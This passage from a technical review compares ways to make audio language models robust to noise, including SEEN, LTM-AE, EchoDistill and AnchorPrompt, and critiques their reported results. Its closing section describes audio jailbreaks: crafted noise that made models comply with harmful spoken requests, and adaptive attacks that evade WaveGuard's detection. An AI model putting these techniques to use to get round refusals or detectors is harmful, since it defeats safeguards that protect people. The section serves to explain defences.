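The gain is positive in all nine rows, but the three models answered the same questions, so this is weaker evidence that SEEN works than nine independent gains would be. Zhang and colleagues also tried different values of λ on the music questions at -10 dB, and λ = 1 was best or tied for best for every model. If they chose λ = 1 based on these results, the music gains are slightly overstated.

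On clean recordings, SEEN changed 1.6% of the answers on average and at most 3.67%, for Step-Audio-2-mini on speech. This is an upper limit on the loss of accuracy, because GSR counts any changed answer as a failure, even a correction. The denoisers changed far more answers on clean audio, from 6.6% for the wavelet method to 14.3% for DFL. Still, SEEN's average loss of GSR on clean audio is more than twice its gain under heavy noise. If losses and gains in GSR count equally, always using SEEN helps only when more than about two thirds of recordings are as noisy as those in the test.

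### Why the gain is small

Zhang and colleagues suggest that loud noise destroys information, which subtraction cannot restore. They add that a recording becomes a long sequence of embeddings, each containing little information, so small distortions can accumulate across the sequence.

Noise can also change an activation along the directions that clean audio uses. Suppose the clean activation was (4,1,0) and noise turned it into (3,0,1). SEEN corrects the third number and produces (3,0,0), but the errors in the first two remain. It cannot detect them because 3 and 0 are ordinary values for clean audio.

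The similarity between treated and clean embeddings partly supports this. At -5 dB, SEEN moved the embedding closer to the clean one for all three models on all three question types. The largest improvement in cosine similarity was from 0.58 to 0.66, for MiniCPM-o on speech. At -10 dB, SEEN moved the embedding further away in six of the nine cases (all but Qwen's three), although GSR rose in all nine. Across all seven noise levels, it brought the embedding closer in 27 of 63 comparisons. The paper's statement that SEEN "consistently narrows the similarity gap" is therefore wrong, although SEEN did much less damage than the denoisers.

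A further test raises doubts about whether the choice of directions matters. Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on the cosine between a noise direction and a clean one in steps from 0.1 to 1. At 1, SEEN removes practically all the main noise directions, including those shared with clean audio. On noisy music, GSR fell by four questions for MiniCPM-o and one for Step-Audio-2-mini, and rose by one for Qwen. The answers may therefore depend little on any of these directions. Subtracting an equal number of random directions would show whether removing the noise subspace has a different effect from removing any other directions.

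### A later test with correct answers

The EchoDistill team compared their retraining method with SEEN and three of the denoisers. They tested the same three models at -10 dB on 1,200 questions of each type and measured accuracy.

SEEN lowered the average accuracy of Step-Audio-2-mini by 3.30 points and raised that of the other two models by 0.02 and 0.09 points. The Fourier method had little effect on average accuracy, which was 59.81% with it and 59.88% without treatment. The wavelet method also had little effect on music, but on speech it lowered the three models' accuracy by 6.45 to 8.80 points, which fits its tendency to remove consonants such as "s" and "f".

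Step-Audio-2-mini's results on everyday sounds show how misleading GSR can be. SEEN raised GSR from 70.42% to 77.16%, but accuracy fell from 63.50% to 59.83%, a net loss of 44 correct answers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error would be only about ±30 answers even if SEEN had switched 240 answers between right and wrong.

In this paper, GSR compares the treated model's answers to noisy recordings with its own answers to clean ones. SEEN made these answers more alike, but agreement between the answers to noisy recordings and the untreated model's clean answers fell from 70.42% to 67.25%. SEEN may have removed something that the model needed for both clean and noisy recordings.

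Agreement with the untreated model's clean answers is also the closest match to GSR in the SEE paper, so it makes comparing the two tests fairer. The table shows the changes caused by SEEN, in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Agreement, first test | Agreement, later test | Accuracy, later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o, music | +0.67 | +0.32 | 0.00 |
| MiniCPM-o, everyday sounds | +0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
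| Qwen2.5-Omni, music | +0.99 | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, everyday sounds | +1.33 | +0.75 | +1.16 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, music | +0.34 | −7.92 | −2.17 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, everyday sounds | +0.66 | −3.17 | −3.67 |

For MiniCPM-o and Qwen, the effects were small in both tests, and the differences between the tests could easily be due to chance. The tests conflict only on Step-Audio-2-mini. The definition of GSR cannot explain this conflict, because both agreement columns use the same kind of reference.

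Differences in noise and calibration are a more likely cause. Qwen's figures in the first test match those Zhang and colleagues give for white noise, while the EchoDistill data cover ten kinds of noise. SEEN can remove only the directions found in calibration, and SEE scores rose much less for new noises than for familiar ones. The questions may also differ, since Zhang and colleagues call their benchmark MMAU but cite the paper on MMAU-Pro, a separate benchmark.

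A misunderstanding of the method is less likely because Yuanhe Zhang, first author of the SEE paper, also co-authored EchoDistill. In the first test, SEEN also reduced Step-Audio-2-mini's average performance on clean audio more than the other models', and it moved Step-Audio-2-mini's embeddings further from the clean ones at -10 dB. The later test deserves more weight because it has four times as many questions and measures whether the answers are right. On that evidence, SEEN has almost no effect on two of the models and harms the third.

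The Fourier method also did worse in the first test. Averaged over music and everyday sounds, it lowered agreement by 3.0 points in that test but raised it by 0.4 points in the later one. The harm a denoiser does therefore depends partly on the noise and the experimental setup.

### A projection that works

Subtracting a few directions can have a large effect when the goal is simpler. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) tried to stop Whisper from writing text for recordings without speech. They used SEEN's subtraction formula in one layer of Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the transcript. To find the directions, they instead calculated the main differences between activations for non-speech recordings where Whisper wrote text and those where it correctly wrote nothing. They needed to remove only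 one to four directions.

After the subtraction, Whisper produced transcripts for 2.44% of non-speech recordings, down from 31.31%, across three model sizes and three collections of sounds. But it also rejected real speech. On the clean speech used for tuning, large-v3's word error rate (WER) rose from 3.96% to 11.59%, and Whisper discarded 9.69% of the recordings as non-speech.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala therefore added a gate. Whisper first processes the recording normally. The program then repeats the decoding with the subtraction only if Whisper's estimated probability that the recording contains no speech reaches a threshold, which is 5% for large-v3. This reduced the WER on the tuning set to 5.32% and the share of discarded recordings to 1.85%. The share of non-speech recordings with a transcript rose only slightly, to 3.74%. On separate test speech, the gated version still raised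 WER by 0.33 to 4.39 points, depending on the model and the recordings.

The effect is probably larger than SEEN's for two reasons. First, these directions separate failures from successes, while SEEN's directions separate noisy audio from clean audio, whether or not the noise changes the answer. Second, the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so Whisper has no lost information to recover. A gate based on SEE could prevent much of the harm SEEN does on clean audio, but it would not increase the gain on noisy recordings.

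### How LTM-AE keeps a known target

*Long-Term Memory-Guided Enhancement for Target Perception in Audio-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Long-Term Memory-Guided Audio Enhancement (LTM-AE), which needs no examples of noise. The user names a category of sound, such as "violin", and the program uses what it has stored about clean violin sounds to adjust the audio embeddings just before they enter the language backbone. SEEN works earlier, in the encoder.

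To build the "memory" for a category c, the program runs clean examples through the model and collects all their audio embeddings. It stores their mean, μ_c, and the k directions along which they vary most, as the columns of a matrix U. The main experiments used 20 three-second clips per category, one minute of audio in total. The program then rebuilds each incoming embedding z from the memory and blends the result with the original:

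$$\hat{z} = \mu_c + UU^{\top}(z-\mu_c), \qquad z' = z + \alpha_c\,(\hat{z} - z)$$

Suppose the violin average is (4,0,0), the only stored direction is (0,1,0), and the incoming embedding is (3,2,2). The embedding differs from the average by (−1,2,2). The program keeps only the part of this difference along the stored direction, (0,2,0), so the rebuilt embedding is (4,2,0). With α at 0.5, the blend is (3.5,2,1). The second number is unchanged, and the other two have moved halfway to the average.

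LTM-AE blends in the original for the same reason as Focus-Then-Listen, to restore some of what the processing removed. But a separator's track contains only sound estimated from the recording, whereas LTM-AE also adds the category's average. If α were 1 and there were no stored directions, the output would be μ_c for every recording.

A calibration step chooses k and α for each category from a list of candidates. The program treats mixtures whose clean target is available and picks the pair that minimises the average squared difference between the treated and clean embeddings:

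$$(k_c,\alpha_c) = \underset{k,\alpha}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \operatorname{mean}\,\lVert z' - z^{\text{clean}}\rVert^2$$

This protects details of the target that can still be recovered from the mixture. But if the mixture contained no usable information, outputting the average violin every time would give the smallest error. Every calibration mixture also contains the target, so the procedure never penalises a setting that creates the impression of a violin where there is none.

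### Results on mixtures of four sounds

Zhou and colleagues tested LTM-AE on their own benchmark, MultiPerception, which has 100 test mixtures for each of 20 categories, including instruments, animals, speech, alarms and breaking glass. Each three-second mixture contains a target and three other sounds, which together have ten times the target's power, so each competing sound is roughly 5 dB louder than the target.

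The team scored the results in three ways. In constrained classification, the model chooses the main sound from a list of 20. In free-form classification, it describes the main sound in its own words, and a program searches the description for category names. Retrieval bypasses the language backbone and compares the average audio embedding with those of clean recordings. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

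| Model | Measure | Clean target | Untreated mixture | LTM-AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Constrained | 66.90 | 9.60 | 47.20 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Free-form | 32.05 | 4.80 | 26.25 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Retrieval | 87.90 | 8.25 | 86.75 |
| Kimi-Audio | Constrained | 58.20 | 8.30 | 59.70 |
| Kimi-Audio | Free-form | 38.45 | 4.90 | 45.80 |
| Kimi-Audio | Retrieval | 80.40 | 11.25 | 75.60 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | Constrained | 72.50 | 10.25 | 42.05 |
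| Step-Audio-2-mini | Free-form | 57.30 | 7.15 | 42.45 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | Retrieval | 88.95 | 10.45 | 78.50 |

These gains are far larger than SEEN's, and they changed little with 50 or 100 clips per category. But the untreated scores are a poor baseline. The prompt asks for the main sound in a mixture where the target is the quietest of four, so a sensible answer that names a louder sound counts as wrong. In free-form classification, an answer that matches more than one category also counts as wrong, even if all the sounds it names are present.

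### Does naming the category give away the answer?

LTM-AE receives the category that the model is then supposed to name. The category isn't in the prompt, but it determines which memory LTM-AE uses, and that memory adds the category's average to every embedding. A high score could therefore mean either that LTM-AE has made the target easier to recognise or that the model has recognised the average.

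Several results support the second possibility. Kimi-Audio scored higher on treated mixtures than on the clean targets in both classification tests. In free-form answers, Qwen2-Audio named the alarm for 44% of clean alarm recordings, 3% of untreated mixtures and 100% of treated ones. An alarm recovered from under three louder sounds should not be easier to recognise than the alarm alone. In retrieval, Qwen2-Audio scored exactly 100% on 13 of the 20 categories after treatment, but on only two with clean recordings. The stored average resembles a typical example, so it may well be easier to classify than a real recording.

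Qwen2-Audio's free-form results also split sharply by category. After treatment, the model named the target in at least half of the mixtures for six categories, including dogs, car horns and alarms, and in at most 1% for the other 14. This pattern would be expected if the answer depends mainly on which memory the program applies. For crow calls, accuracy was 38% on clean recordings, 4% on untreated mixtures and 0% after treatment.

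Zhou and colleagues tested for this problem by applying the piano memory to 100 recordings without a piano and asking Qwen2-Audio to describe the main sound. None of its answers mentioned a piano, before or after treatment. But in the same free-form test, Qwen2-Audio also failed to mention a piano for any of the 100 clean piano recordings, so the test can't show whether the memory makes the model detect pianos that aren't there.

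The same control would be much more informative with the alarm memory, because Qwen2-Audio named the alarm in every treated mixture that contained one. Kimi-Audio would suit the piano test, because it named the piano in 46% of clean piano recordings and 90% of treated mixtures. If either model often reported the sound when it was absent, the method could not be used to detect it. A fair baseline would also give the untreated model the same hint in words, for example by asking whether the recording contains an alarm.

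### Recovering words

Transcription is a stronger test, because the category "speech" doesn't reveal which words the speaker used. Zhou and colleagues built a speech memory for Qwen2-Audio from 500 clean clips, with eight stored directions and α set to 0.7. They tested it on 100 speech mixtures containing 880 words.

| Treatment | WER (%) | Wrong, missing or added words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.07 | 203 |
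| LTM-AE | 33.75 | 297 |
| LTM-AE with trained gate | 14.77 | 130 |

Ordinary LTM-AE made the transcripts worse. With these settings, it keeps each embedding's variation along eight directions and shrinks its remaining difference from the speech average to 30% of its size. Eight directions may be enough to represent speech in general, but distinguishing between words evidently requires more. The model still transcribed many of the words correctly, so the treated embeddings retained information from the recording as well as the speech average.

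The gated version adds a small neural network that decides how much of the correction to apply at each moment. It receives the original embedding and the proposed correction, and outputs a number g between 0 and 1:

$$z_{\text{gate}} = z + g\,\alpha_c\,(\hat{z}-z)$$

The embedding receives none of the correction at g = 0 and all of it at g = 1. The team kept the audio language model fixed and trained the gate on 100 other mixtures to improve the transcripts and bring the embeddings closer to those of clean speech.

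The gate cut WER by 8.3 points compared with no treatment. The margin of error is about ±3.6 points if word errors are independent. Errors tend to cluster within recordings, so the true margin is somewhat wider, but the improvement is probably real. This is the best evidence that LTM-AE can help a model recover information that the user didn't supply.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the memory. The gate learned from correct transcripts, while ordinary LTM-AE calibration only compares embeddings. A fixed, weaker correction might also have lowered the WER, as light denoising did for Whisper. A small network trained on the same 100 mixtures without a memory would be another useful comparison. The result also covers only one model and short clips of read English.

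### Known noise or known target

SEEN and LTM-AE both use stored directions, but in opposite ways. SEEN removes at most 50 noise directions from each layer and keeps everything else, so a mistake usually does limited damage, but noise missing from the calibration gets through. LTM-AE keeps the stored directions of one category and weakens everything else, so it can suppress noise that nobody anticipated, but it also suppresses any detail of the target that those directions don't cover.

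The two methods also suit different products. SEEN needs predictable noise, as in a car. LTM-AE suits a device that listens for breaking glass, where the maker knows the target sound but can't predict the noise. But such a device mainly has to detect whether glass broke at all, and LTM-AE has not yet passed a meaningful test on recordings without the target sound.

For a general assistant, the noise and the target are often both unknown. When a user asks "what do you hear?", LTM-AE has no category to select, and SEEN may remove part of the answer. Focus-Then-Listen's router could choose a memory when the user names a sound, but LTM-AE selects only one category, and a request such as "what did she say after the alarm went off?" needs two.

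## Training the model to cope with noise

The simplest kind of retraining is fine-tuning on noisy data. Developers mix noise into recordings whose correct answers they know, then continue the model's ordinary training on those recordings. A cleaning method is worth using only if it works better than this fine-tuning or takes fewer resources.

Many developers already include some noise in training. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) added babble, vehicle noise or music to 20% of the clean samples used to train a speech recogniser built on a language model. *The Silent Thought* (2026) trained a spoken dialogue model with noise from a stock of 10,000 clips added to the user's speech half the time. The added noise is usually mild. NIM4-ASR's signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 dB and a standard deviation of 5 dB, so only about one noisy sample in 30,000 is at -10 dB or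 worse, the level used in most tests of SEEN and EchoDistill.

### Which noises to train on

Training with noise can help or hurt, depending on the type of noise. Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, fine-tuned Whisper on 50 hours of English speech to write Hindi translations. Its word error rate (WER) against the reference translations was 57.2% after training on clean speech alone, 55.6% after training with noise from 12 real environments, and 62.7% after training with white noise. Simulated noise that imitated the real environments' frequencies, changes in loudness, clicks and background chatter did as well as the real recordings. Training a second model, SeamlessM4T, with added room echo made its performance worse on both noisy and clean speech.

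Training can also help a model cope with noises it didn't include. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) tested Whisper on Javanese and Sundanese speech with eight classes of noise held out of training. At negative SNRs, the medium-sized model had a WER of 199% in Sundanese after fine-tuning on clean speech alone, and 56% after training that included noise or blanked out parts of the spectrogram.

Another option is to avoid depending on noise examples. *VIB-AVSR* (2026) trains a recogniser that uses video of the speaker as well as audio, and adds a bottleneck that limits how much information passes from the input to the language model. Even when trained only on clean speech, this recogniser made fewer errors in babble at every noise level than a similar one without the bottleneck.

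### What retraining can cost on clean audio

In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest experiments of this kind. They started from Qwen3-ASR, a speech recogniser that contains a language model, and trained it on 2.4 million clips with simulated noise, echo, distance, distortion and dropouts. They discarded clips with a WER above 70% because these made training unstable.

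On noisy speech at 0 dB, the WER fell from 23.97% to 19.80%. On clean speech, it rose from 6.25% to 7.44% for recordings of the European Parliament and from 3.93% to 5.43% on one Chinese test, but fell from 7.42% to 5.80% on another. Xie and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to send clean recordings to the original model and degraded ones to the retrained model. This brought the WER on the parliamentary recordings back to 6.26%, while the average on noisy tests rose only from 6.70% to 6.76%.

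An audio language model has more skills than a speech recogniser, so further training can damage more of them. *Encode Once, Decode Never* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni to mark when words occur in speech, a task unrelated to noise. The model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.7% on MMAU, an audio question benchmark, and from 61.2% to 56.9% on music questions. Training a model to handle noisy speech can itself damage other kinds of listening. In *What Actually Makes Correlation-Based SSL Distillation Noise-Robust?* (2026), a small speech model trained for robustness lost less accuracy to noise on environmental sounds, but it identified only 54% of singers in clean recordings, compared with 68% for the ordinary version. The paper attributes the lower singer accuracy to training alterations that removed pitch and timbre cues.

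Developers can limit the damage by changing less of the model. One common technique, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *UAF* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on speech at several noise levels and found almost equal error rates. At 2 dB, the error rate was 5.34% with LoRA and 5.94% with full fine-tuning, and at 15 dB it was 1.30% and 1.22%. LoRA also needed much less memory and training time.

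The part that converts sound for the language backbone may be the most useful to train. In *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a spoken dialogue model scored as well with background room noise as without it once its adapter and the layer that combines its audio channels were trained. Training lowered the energy of the vectors for moments that contained only room noise, so the model in effect learned its own filter. The test had only 13 items and one training run per setting. For models that round their audio vectors to a codebook, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StableToken*, trained the rounding step, using several parallel branches that vote on each code so that noise is less likely to change it.

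### How EchoDistill works

Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model the correct answer to a noisy question. EchoDistill also shows it how its own next-word probabilities would have looked with clean audio. Luo and colleagues start with two identical copies of a model. The student receives the noisy recording and learns, while the teacher receives the clean version and stays frozen. A training step has four parts:

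1. The student writes several answers to a question about the noisy recording, and a program scores them against the correct answer.
2. The program runs each answer through both copies. At every position, each copy assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the answer so far.
3. Training pulls the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. Training also makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely.

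Once training is over, the developer discards the teacher and runs the student like any other model.

On-policy distillation uses the student's own answers instead of a fixed set of model answers. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) explains that this is an advantage because the teacher gives guidance on the text the student actually produces, including its mistakes. If noise leads the student to begin an answer badly, it learns how to continue from there.

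The distance between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an answer of T words, with q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's,

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} q_t(w)\,\ln\frac{q_t(w)}{p_t(w)}$$

The distillation loss is the average of D over the student's answers to the question. (In practice the "words" are tokens, which can be parts of words.)

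Suppose the answer is "barking dog", and only "dog" and "fox" are possible as the second word. With the clean recording, the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With the noisy one, the student gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence at this position is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

If the copies agree completely on "barking", the divergence at that word is zero, and D, the average over the two words, is 0.113. If training moves the student's probabilities for the second word to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence at that word drops to 0.037.

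EchoDistill's ordering of the two distributions mainly penalises the student for giving a low probability to a word that is likely under the teacher. *Reward-Tilted On-Policy Distillation for Acoustic Grounding in Audio-Language Models* (2026) starts from the reverse ordering, which mainly penalises the student for favouring a word that is unlikely under the teacher. It also runs the teacher without audio and gives more weight to words that become more probable when the audio is present.

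### The reward and the gate

The program that scores the answers also adds a bonus for agreement with the teacher:

$$\bar r = \operatorname{clip}\left(r + \beta\, b\, e^{-D},\ -1,\ 2\right)$$

Here r is the score for the task, β sets the size of the bonus, and clip keeps the result between -1 and 2. The gate b is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a correct answer scores 1 and β is 0.5, "barking dog" earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.89 ≈ 1.45. A wrong answer that scores 0 stays at 0, however closely the two copies agree on it.

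The gate is necessary because the teacher makes mistakes. Qwen2.5-Omni answers about 23% of the test questions wrongly even on clean audio. But the gate applies only to the bonus, so the distillation loss still pulls the student toward the teacher's mistakes. This did little harm. When the teacher was wrong, the student gave the same wrong answer 34.15% of the time after training, compared with 33.87% before.

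EchoDistill uses the rewards in an adapted version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. It subtracts the average reward for the question from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. It also computes the ratio of the student's typical probability per word for the answer, given noisy audio, to the teacher's, given clean audio. Training raises the probability of an above-average answer until this ratio is slightly above 1, and lowers the probability of a below-average answer until the ratio is slightly below 1.

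### Results at -10 dB

Luo and colleagues trained on 14,397 pairs of clean and noisy recordings from MMAR, with ten types of noise and SNRs from -10 to 30 dB. MMAR has only about 1,000 questions, so the pairs evidently reuse the same questions with different noise. They tested on 3,600 MMAU questions at -10 dB. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni in per cent. The middle two rows show versions of ordinary fine-tuning on noisy audio.

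| Training | Noisy audio | Clean audio | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.33 | 76.56 | – |
| Noisy-SFT | 60.31 | 76.56 | 5.65 |
| NoiseAug-SFT | 60.00 | 76.56 | 3.87 |
| EchoDistill | 62.94 | 77.56 | 20.97 |

EchoDistill corrected 297 answers on noisy audio but turned 167 correct answers wrong. The 95% interval for the gain in accuracy is 2.4 to 4.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, EchoDistill recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to noise.

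Oddly, both fine-tuned models score exactly the same on clean audio as the untreated model, 76.56%, so each must have answered 2,756 of the 3,600 questions correctly. In another test by the same team, on 470 questions, the two lost 4.0 and 4.3 points on clean audio, and EchoDistill lost 1.9 points, or nine questions. EchoDistill's one-point gain on clean audio in the main test may therefore not carry over to other questions. The team did not run the 470-question test on the other two models.

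Those models also gained much less on noisy audio. The next table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with the untreated model. The last column compares EchoDistill's average with that of the best cleaning method in the test.

| Model | Music | Everyday sounds | Speech | Average | Lead over best cleaning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +0.17 | +8.66 | +2.09 | +3.64 | 3.43 |
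| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | +1.06 | +0.26 | +1.22 | +0.85 | 0.76 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | +0.58 | +0.17 | −0.13 | +0.21 | 0.04 |

Most of the headline result comes from Step-Audio-2-mini's answers about everyday sounds. These became much more consistent, with the model's generation success rate (GSR) rising by 7.6 points, but hardly more accurate.

It is also unclear which parts of the method matter. On Qwen2.5-Omni, distillation alone reached 61.15%, reinforcement learning alone reached 59.94%, and a standard combination of GRPO with a clean-audio teacher reached 61.50%. Removing the gate from EchoDistill lowered its accuracy from 62.94% to 61.03%, and replacing its student–teacher ratio with the usual one lowered it to 60.97%. Both reduced versions did slightly worse than distillation alone, which is strange if each part helps. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point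 or two could be luck. On 600 recordings mixed with fresh noise, EchoDistill led the standard combination by 1.17 points, with an interval from -1.33 to 3.67. The evidence for learning from a clean-audio teacher is therefore stronger than the evidence for EchoDistill's specific method.

### Where the gains stop

In a test with 1,200 questions at different noise levels, EchoDistill improved Qwen2.5-Omni's score by 6.00 points at -10 dB, 2.08 at -5 dB, 1.17 at 0 dB and 0.08 at 5 dB, but lowered it by 1.25 points at 10 dB.

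With six noises held out of training, including rain, keyboard typing and a ticking clock, the gain at -10 dB was smaller, at 2.00 points, with an interval from 0.11 to 4.00. The average gain over three noise levels was 0.81 points, with an interval that included zero. On three other benchmarks at -10 dB, accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.5 points, but only the largest gain, on questions about spoken dialogues, was clearly more than chance.

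EchoDistill did not help with damage other than added noise. Across 15 conditions with clipping, codecs, echo, filtering or limited bandwidth, accuracy changed by -0.47 points, with an interval from -2.24 to 1.31. But these distortions were mild and had lowered the untreated model's accuracy by only about one point, from 76.33% to 75.36%, so there was little room for improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence about severe distortion.

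### Does the trained model use the recording?

Luo and colleagues also tested the trained model on the controls with random, shuffled and silent audio. The table shows percentage accuracy at -10 dB on the same 1,200 questions.

| Model | Matching audio | Random | Shuffled | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 57.33 | 52.00 | 54.00 | 55.00 |
| EchoDistill | 63.33 | 56.92 | 60.25 | 59.33 |
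| Gain | +6.00 | +4.92 | +6.25 | +4.33 |

The trained model uses the recording, since it scored 3.1 to 6.4 points higher with the matching audio than with the others, and all three intervals exclude zero. But training raised accuracy by almost as much when the audio was useless. With silence, the trained model scored 59.33%, which is higher than the model without this training scored with the actual noisy recording.

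Much of the gain may therefore come from better guessing based on the question and the answer options. This would also explain why the gain disappears in milder noise, where the model needs to guess less. Results on 300 open-ended questions, which have no answer options, are consistent with this. The trained model scored 12 points higher with matching audio than with random audio, but only 2 points higher than the untreated model, with an interval from -4.3 to 8.3.

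### Learning a prompt instead of new weights

*AnchorPrompt* also uses a clean-audio teacher but freezes all the model's weights. It trains eight vectors inserted between the audio embeddings and the question, a total of 28,672 numbers for Qwen2.5-Omni. Training pushes the model to give the same answer on noisy audio as it gave on clean audio. For complete silence and noise at -20 dB, the target is a refusal. The training doesn't use the correct answers.

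The table shows percentage accuracy without and with the learned prompt. The noisy scores combine white noise at 10 and 0 dB.

| Model | MMAU, clean | MMAU, noisy | MMAR, clean | MMAR, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.4 → 73.3 | 67.8 → 67.2 | 54.2 → 62.3 | 46.2 → 56.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 74.8 → 76.7 | 67.2 → 74.7 | 62.0 → 69.5 | 50.2 → 66.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 75.5 → 74.4 | 73.6 → 71.4 | 57.8 → 59.2 | 53.8 → 53.9 |

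Some of these gains are larger than EchoDistill's, but many probably come from fewer refusals, which count as wrong answers. On clean audio, Qwen2.5-Omni originally refused 14.4% of MMAR questions and 3.0% of MMAU questions. It improved greatly on MMAR but not at all on MMAU. Audio Flamingo 3 never refused on either benchmark, and it gained almost nothing in noise.

The learned prompt did teach the models to refuse to answer when the audio was silent. Given silence, Audio Flamingo 3 answered every MMAU question without the prompt and 6.7% with it. The training included silence, so this doesn't show that the model can recognise missing evidence in general. *Listen Like a Teacher* (2025) uses a similar idea for Whisper, pairing recordings of noise alone with empty transcripts in 1% of the training data.

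### Training compared with cleaning

The methods differ in what a developer must have before using them.

| Method | Data | Access to the model | Extra work per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made waveform denoiser | None | None | One pass through the denoiser |
| Focus-Then-Listen | None, with a ready-made separator | None | Separation and a call to the router |
| SEEN | Clean requests and about 50 recordings of noise | Encoder activations | Very little |
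| LTM-AE | About 20 clean clips per target sound, plus mixtures for calibration | Audio embeddings | Very little |
| AnchorPrompt | 1,200 questions with clean audio, plus noise | Weights, for training only | Eight more vectors in the prompt |
| EchoDistill | 14,397 clean and noisy pairs with correct answers | Weights | None |

Developers can mix noise into clean recordings by computer, so the need for noisy data for each task is a smaller obstacle to retraining than Yin and colleagues suggest in their argument for cleaning. They also argue that retraining is expensive, but it need not be. AnchorPrompt took 3.3 hours on a single graphics card for Qwen2.5-Omni. EchoDistill needs more computation because every step generates several answers and runs two copies of the model. Developers must also repeat the training for each new model, whereas they can keep the same denoiser and only need to test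 it again.

A harder limit is that a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't change the model's weights or activations. It can only clean the waveform, ask the user to repeat the request or choose another model.

For a developer who has the model's weights, the best choice depends on the noise and the task. At -10 dB, EchoDistill clearly beat the cleaning methods on Qwen2.5-Omni, but on Step-Audio-2-mini it was barely better than no treatment. In moderate noise, neither EchoDistill nor AnchorPrompt clearly improved Qwen2.5-Omni's answers on MMAU. The case for retraining is stronger in transcription. At 0 dB, Mega-ASR made 17% fewer errors than the model it was trained from, while many denoisers raised the error rates of robust recognisers.

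The retrained version also need not process every recording. With LoRA, a program can switch off the added matrices and recover the original model exactly, so a noise detector could choose between the two versions, as Mega-ASR's classifier does.

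## Cleaning audio that was altered on purpose

Someone can deliberately add a disturbance to a recording to make a speech recogniser write a different sentence, or to make an audio language model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The second kind of attack is called a jailbreak.

A deliberate disturbance can be very faint. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) altered 100 recordings so that the recogniser DeepSpeech transcribed every one as a phrase they had chosen. On average, the peaks of the disturbance were 45 dB below those of the speech, while the background noise of a quiet room is about 31 dB below a person talking.

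A faint sound added on purpose can have a large effect because its maker designs it to. Suppose a program adds up the 16,000 samples of a one-second clip, and a disturbance moves each sample up or down by 0.001. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by 0.001 × √16,000 ≈ 0.13. If someone chooses every direction to raise the total, it rises by 16. Both disturbances have the same power, and therefore the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), but the chosen one has about 126 times the effect.

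In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in real models when they added noise to 246 harmful spoken requests. Random noise never made Qwen2-Audio or LLaMA-Omni comply, while chosen noise succeeded 79% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 92% on LLaMA-Omni. The random noise was milder in one respect, since it gave Whisper an average word error rate (WER) of about 1% on the requests, compared with 11% for the chosen noise.

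An attacker may also know which filter the system uses and design the disturbance to get through it. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack. A defence tested only against attackers who didn't know about it may fail once its design becomes public.

Some jailbreaks add no noise to the audio. The attacker words the request persuasively and has a synthetic voice read it aloud, so a denoiser has nothing to remove.

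### Comparing transcripts before and after a change

WaveGuard detects deliberately altered recordings by changing the sound slightly, which often stops the alteration from working. It transcribes the recording before and after the change, and flags it if the share of characters that differ exceeds a threshold. In one example, an altered recording was transcribed as "hey google" before the change and as the original sentence, "this is no place for you", after it.

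Hussain and colleagues tried five changes. The three simple ones are lowering the sampling rate, rounding the samples to 6 bits, and filtering out high and low frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description, either a mel spectrogram or a model of the vocal tract called linear predictive coding. The table shows the percentage of recordings that the program correctly classified as altered or unaltered. Guessing would give 50%. The informed attacker designed each disturbance to produce the same false transcript before and after the change. The disturbance's sample values were limited to 500, 1,000 or 4,000 on a scale that runs to 32,768.

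| Change | Uninformed attacker | Informed, limit 500 | Informed, limit 1,000 | Informed, limit 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 100 | 50 | – | – |
| Rounding | 98.5 | 50 | – | – |
| Filtering | 99.5 | 50 | – | – |
| Mel spectrogram | 100 | 95.5 | 84 | 50 |
| Linear predictive coding | 100 | 86 | 72.5 | 50 |

The three simple changes became useless against an informed attacker. The other two also failed, but only when the disturbance's peaks were within about 15 to 17 dB of the speech's, loud enough to hear easily. The check therefore forces the attacker to make the disturbance louder, which helps if a person is listening.

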